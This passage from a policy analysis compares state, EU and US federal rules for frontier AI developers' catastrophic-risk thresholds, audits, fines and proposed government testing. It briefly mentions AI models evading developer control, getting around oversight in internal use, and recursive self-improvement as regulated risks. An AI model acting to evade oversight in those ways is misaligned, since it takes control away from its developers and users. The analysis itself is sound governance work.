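| Who judges whether the framework is adequate? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The developer, and the Commission can intervene |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

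The main duties in the three states apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations.

### What California asks for

SB 53's central provision, section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. One is how it defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and assesses models against them. The law does not specify how many thresholds a developer needs, how precise they must be or where they should lie, so a company could probably comply with wording as loose as Amazon's "material uplift".

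The developer also decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require it to use any. An earlier version of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) would have required a yearly independent audit from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

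Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The state can therefore learn about a danger before the developer releases a model, but only if the developer has assessed the risk.

The law makes it harder for a developer to change a threshold without the public noticing. Within 30 days of a material change to its framework, the developer must publish the new version and a justification for the change. Google DeepMind would probably have had to publish a justification in 2025, had the law applied then, when it stopped giving a doubling as its example of accelerated AI progress. But a developer can publish its justification after the change takes effect, and the justification doesn't need anyone's approval.

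### Silence and mistakes

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that doesn't publish a required document, doesn't follow its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fine.

A developer that tests a model properly but wrongly concludes that it is below a threshold has probably not broken the law, because the rule against misleading statements has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that ignored its own results could not rely on that exception. The rule therefore gives the Attorney General a reason to examine the evidence behind a developer's conclusion, even though no outsider has to check it beforehand.

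It is less clear how the law would treat a true but incomplete statement. A court might have to decide whether an understatement like the one METR found in Anthropic's August risk report was "materially" misleading, and the company could answer that METR had agreed the risk was low.

These penalties also give developers a reason to write vague thresholds. The state can only hold a developer to what it wrote, so a more testable threshold carries more legal risk. A company that promises to act when a model scores 60% on a named test breaks the law if it sees a score of 61% and does nothing, but one that promises to act on "significant" uplift can dispute what "significant" means.

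### New York's weaker second version

New York first passed a stricter law. The version signed in December 2025 would have prohibited deployments that posed risks of critical harm, whatever the developer's framework allowed, according to *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and in 2026 she signed an amendment that brought the law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million.

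New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds, which is slightly more demanding than California's wording, but it does not require them to be audited.

New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. The office can adopt rules and consider requiring developers to report or publish more. The office might use this power to ask why a company set a threshold where it did. The law's text does not clearly allow the office to set a different one.

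### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers almost the same subjects as California's law. Its duty to publish a framework begins on 1 January 2028. From that date, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, the company must also hire an independent auditor every year.

The company may pay the auditor, but payment cannot depend on the result, and neither party can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises without taking notes. The law does not expressly give the auditor access to the models.

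The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. That section requires the company to follow its own framework, so if the framework promises a test before release, the auditor should check whether the test took place. The section also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who took the ban seriously would have to check whether the evidence supported the company's claim that a model was below a threshold.

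In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley predicts that audits will require companies to substantiate their judgements about model safety and show that their safeguards work. Some auditors may ask for this evidence, but the law does not require their reports to give an opinion on whether a threshold is in the right place or whether the promised safeguards would be enough.

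The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state agency and the Attorney General also receive a redacted copy. Officials may therefore have to judge the company without the evidence the auditor found most informative, as METR's readers did when Anthropic redacted its assessment.

### Which dangers the states cover

All three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts much higher, at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. If a company designed its thresholds only around OpenAI's definition, they might not cover an attack that killed 200 people, which the states would count as a catastrophe.

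The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The state definition might exclude a model that made a human hacker far more effective, because the human would still be in charge. Amazon's cyber threshold covers this danger, since it is about help for a moderately skilled person.

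For weapons, the states exclude information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so another company's chatbot does not count as an existing source. Google similarly uses a baseline without generative AI.

The law's list of harms does not include automated AI research. To bring it under the law, a developer would have to treat it as a route to one of the listed harms, as Amazon does when it connects faster research to weapons and cyberattacks. The law also requires frameworks to cover the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight, but a company that deleted its threshold for automated research could still argue that the law never required one.

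### Europe's risk tiers

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Its threshold for these models is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice can use it to show that they comply, while other companies must show this in some other way.

Under the code's safety chapter, a company must define measurable tiers for four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

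These rules seem to have changed what companies promise. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its separate Frontier Governance Framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation as well as for the other three risks.

A company must also have qualified independent evaluators test its model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the company looked early for suitable evaluators and could not find any. The second exception is realistic while there are so few evaluators, but it rewards companies that do not search very hard.

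The code requires a company to review both whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework. The Illinois audit does not separate these two questions, but under the code the company reviews itself. The European Commission supervises companies and receives their frameworks. It can evaluate a model if the company's information is insufficient, and can require the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model.

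The potential fines are also much larger. A 3% fine on a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, whereas a $1 million fine is about 0.005% of $20 billion.

A company could meet the code's formal requirements without being safe. METR (2025) published a framework template based mainly on the code's safety chapter, with example wording for companies to adapt. METR warned that it did not believe the template was state of the art or would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

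### A dangerous model below its threshold

Suppose a developer sets its weapons threshold far too high. It tests a new model honestly, finds it below the threshold, and releases it with weak safeguards. The model could still help a novice make a chemical weapon.

In California and New York, the developer has probably complied, because it published a framework, followed it and reported its results in good faith. If someone then uses the model in an attack, the developer must report the incident, but the misplaced threshold is not itself a violation. In Illinois, an auditor could examine everything and correctly report substantial compliance. The European Commission could ask whether the developer had met its underlying duty to reduce systemic risk, though it would need enough expertise to notice the problem before the attack.

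A more cautious developer might set the threshold in the right place but skip one of the tests it promised. Even if its model turned out to be harmless, that developer would have broken its framework and could face a fine in any of the three states, while the first developer could not.

### Trust, then verify

*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, defends California's approach. It argues that policymakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. The report says government bodies should then verify the companies' claims.

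So far, California relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. The state receives reports and can punish false ones, but SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to test a model. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, get enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. They also treat the level of detail in frameworks as something California has yet to decide. That decision matters for thresholds because an auditor or prosecutor can do little with a vague one.

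### The federal government's voluntary framework

No federal law in the United States requires thresholds. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could access the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls (restrictions on supplying technology to foreigners) to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these interventions amount to a licensing system in practice.

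The argument does not depend on the order's label. A licence is permission that a company needs before it can sell something. If the government can take a model off the market shortly after release, a sensible company will seek approval first, even if the law doesn't require it. Unlike under formal licensing, however, no company has a legal duty to apply. One case that lasted 19 days is also limited evidence of how officials will treat the next model.

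The lack of published criteria is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to check the government's decisions. Outsiders can at least criticise Amazon's threshold, because Amazon has published it. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that it was still unclear how the government's review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. By early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

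### Proposals to let government draw the line

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal that names no sponsor, would take the choice of thresholds away from companies. The standards agency NIST would work with the Department of Energy's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. They would publish both within six months. The proposal models this system on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories.

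Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants, with full access to facilities and models. They would test whether safeguards matched a model's hazard level while the company was still building the model. This would solve the problem of late checks that Astra exposed. The hazard scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

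Other proposals divide the work differently. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, also wants binding federal standards and government examiners. It would let accredited private verifiers help only once their market is strong enough to resist capture by the companies they check. Under the *Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from July, licensed independent bodies would assess whether a developer's framework is adequate. That would be a threshold review as well as an audit, which none of the three state laws provides.

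In December, Microsoft, itself a developer with a safety framework, called for mandatory government testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that governments test "frontier-defining" models before release, set the standards and keep authority over the important decisions. The requirement would currently fall mainly on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models are the most capable, so Microsoft would be asking more of its rivals than of itself, though the proposal may still be right.

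For automated AI research, Microsoft wants graduated limits that tighten as systems become more autonomous and capable. California is considering a limit too. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Recommendations in November would let the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout development, shut down dangerous models in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input".

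If legislators adopted that description as a definition, the legal threshold would apply about as late as Amazon's. Microsoft's graduated limits could apply earlier. The wording may soon matter because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026).

### Objections to government thresholds

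Governments may not have the people or the methods to check compliance. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, objected that its main requirements relied on things that did not yet exist, including ways to measure recursive self-improvement and a supply of certified assessors. The Institute expected these to take years to build. The experts are also in demand elsewhere. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

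Microsoft says governments can build on methods that companies and outside evaluators already use. This would save time, but a government that used the companies' tests would miss whatever those tests miss. AISI's network for testing the Astra models is a better precedent because a public body designed it, though it took five months to cover one kind of danger.

Rules may also be outdated by the time they take effect. At the pace METR measured in November, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in two years. A benchmark score written into law could become useless within that time. Agencies could describe the dangerous ability in the rule and update the tests separately, as Google does with its alert thresholds. They would need the power to change tests without lengthy rulemaking.

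Lorica (2026) is sceptical of new regulation and thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, he asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. More staff would not solve this problem. Developers have struggled with the same question in their own thresholds, and Anthropic changed its answer several times in two years. A company can reword its policy in a day, but a badly worded law might ban ordinary software engineering or permit nearly everything until a legislature amended it.

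Political pressure could push a government's threshold in either direction. Officials may set it too high because they want their country to win a technological race, or apply it unfairly to a company they dislike. Newsom accuses President Trump of leaving regulation to the companies, yet Trump's Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. A published hazard scale would give a company some protection against arbitrary treatment, because officials who ordered a model off the market would have to show which level it had reached.
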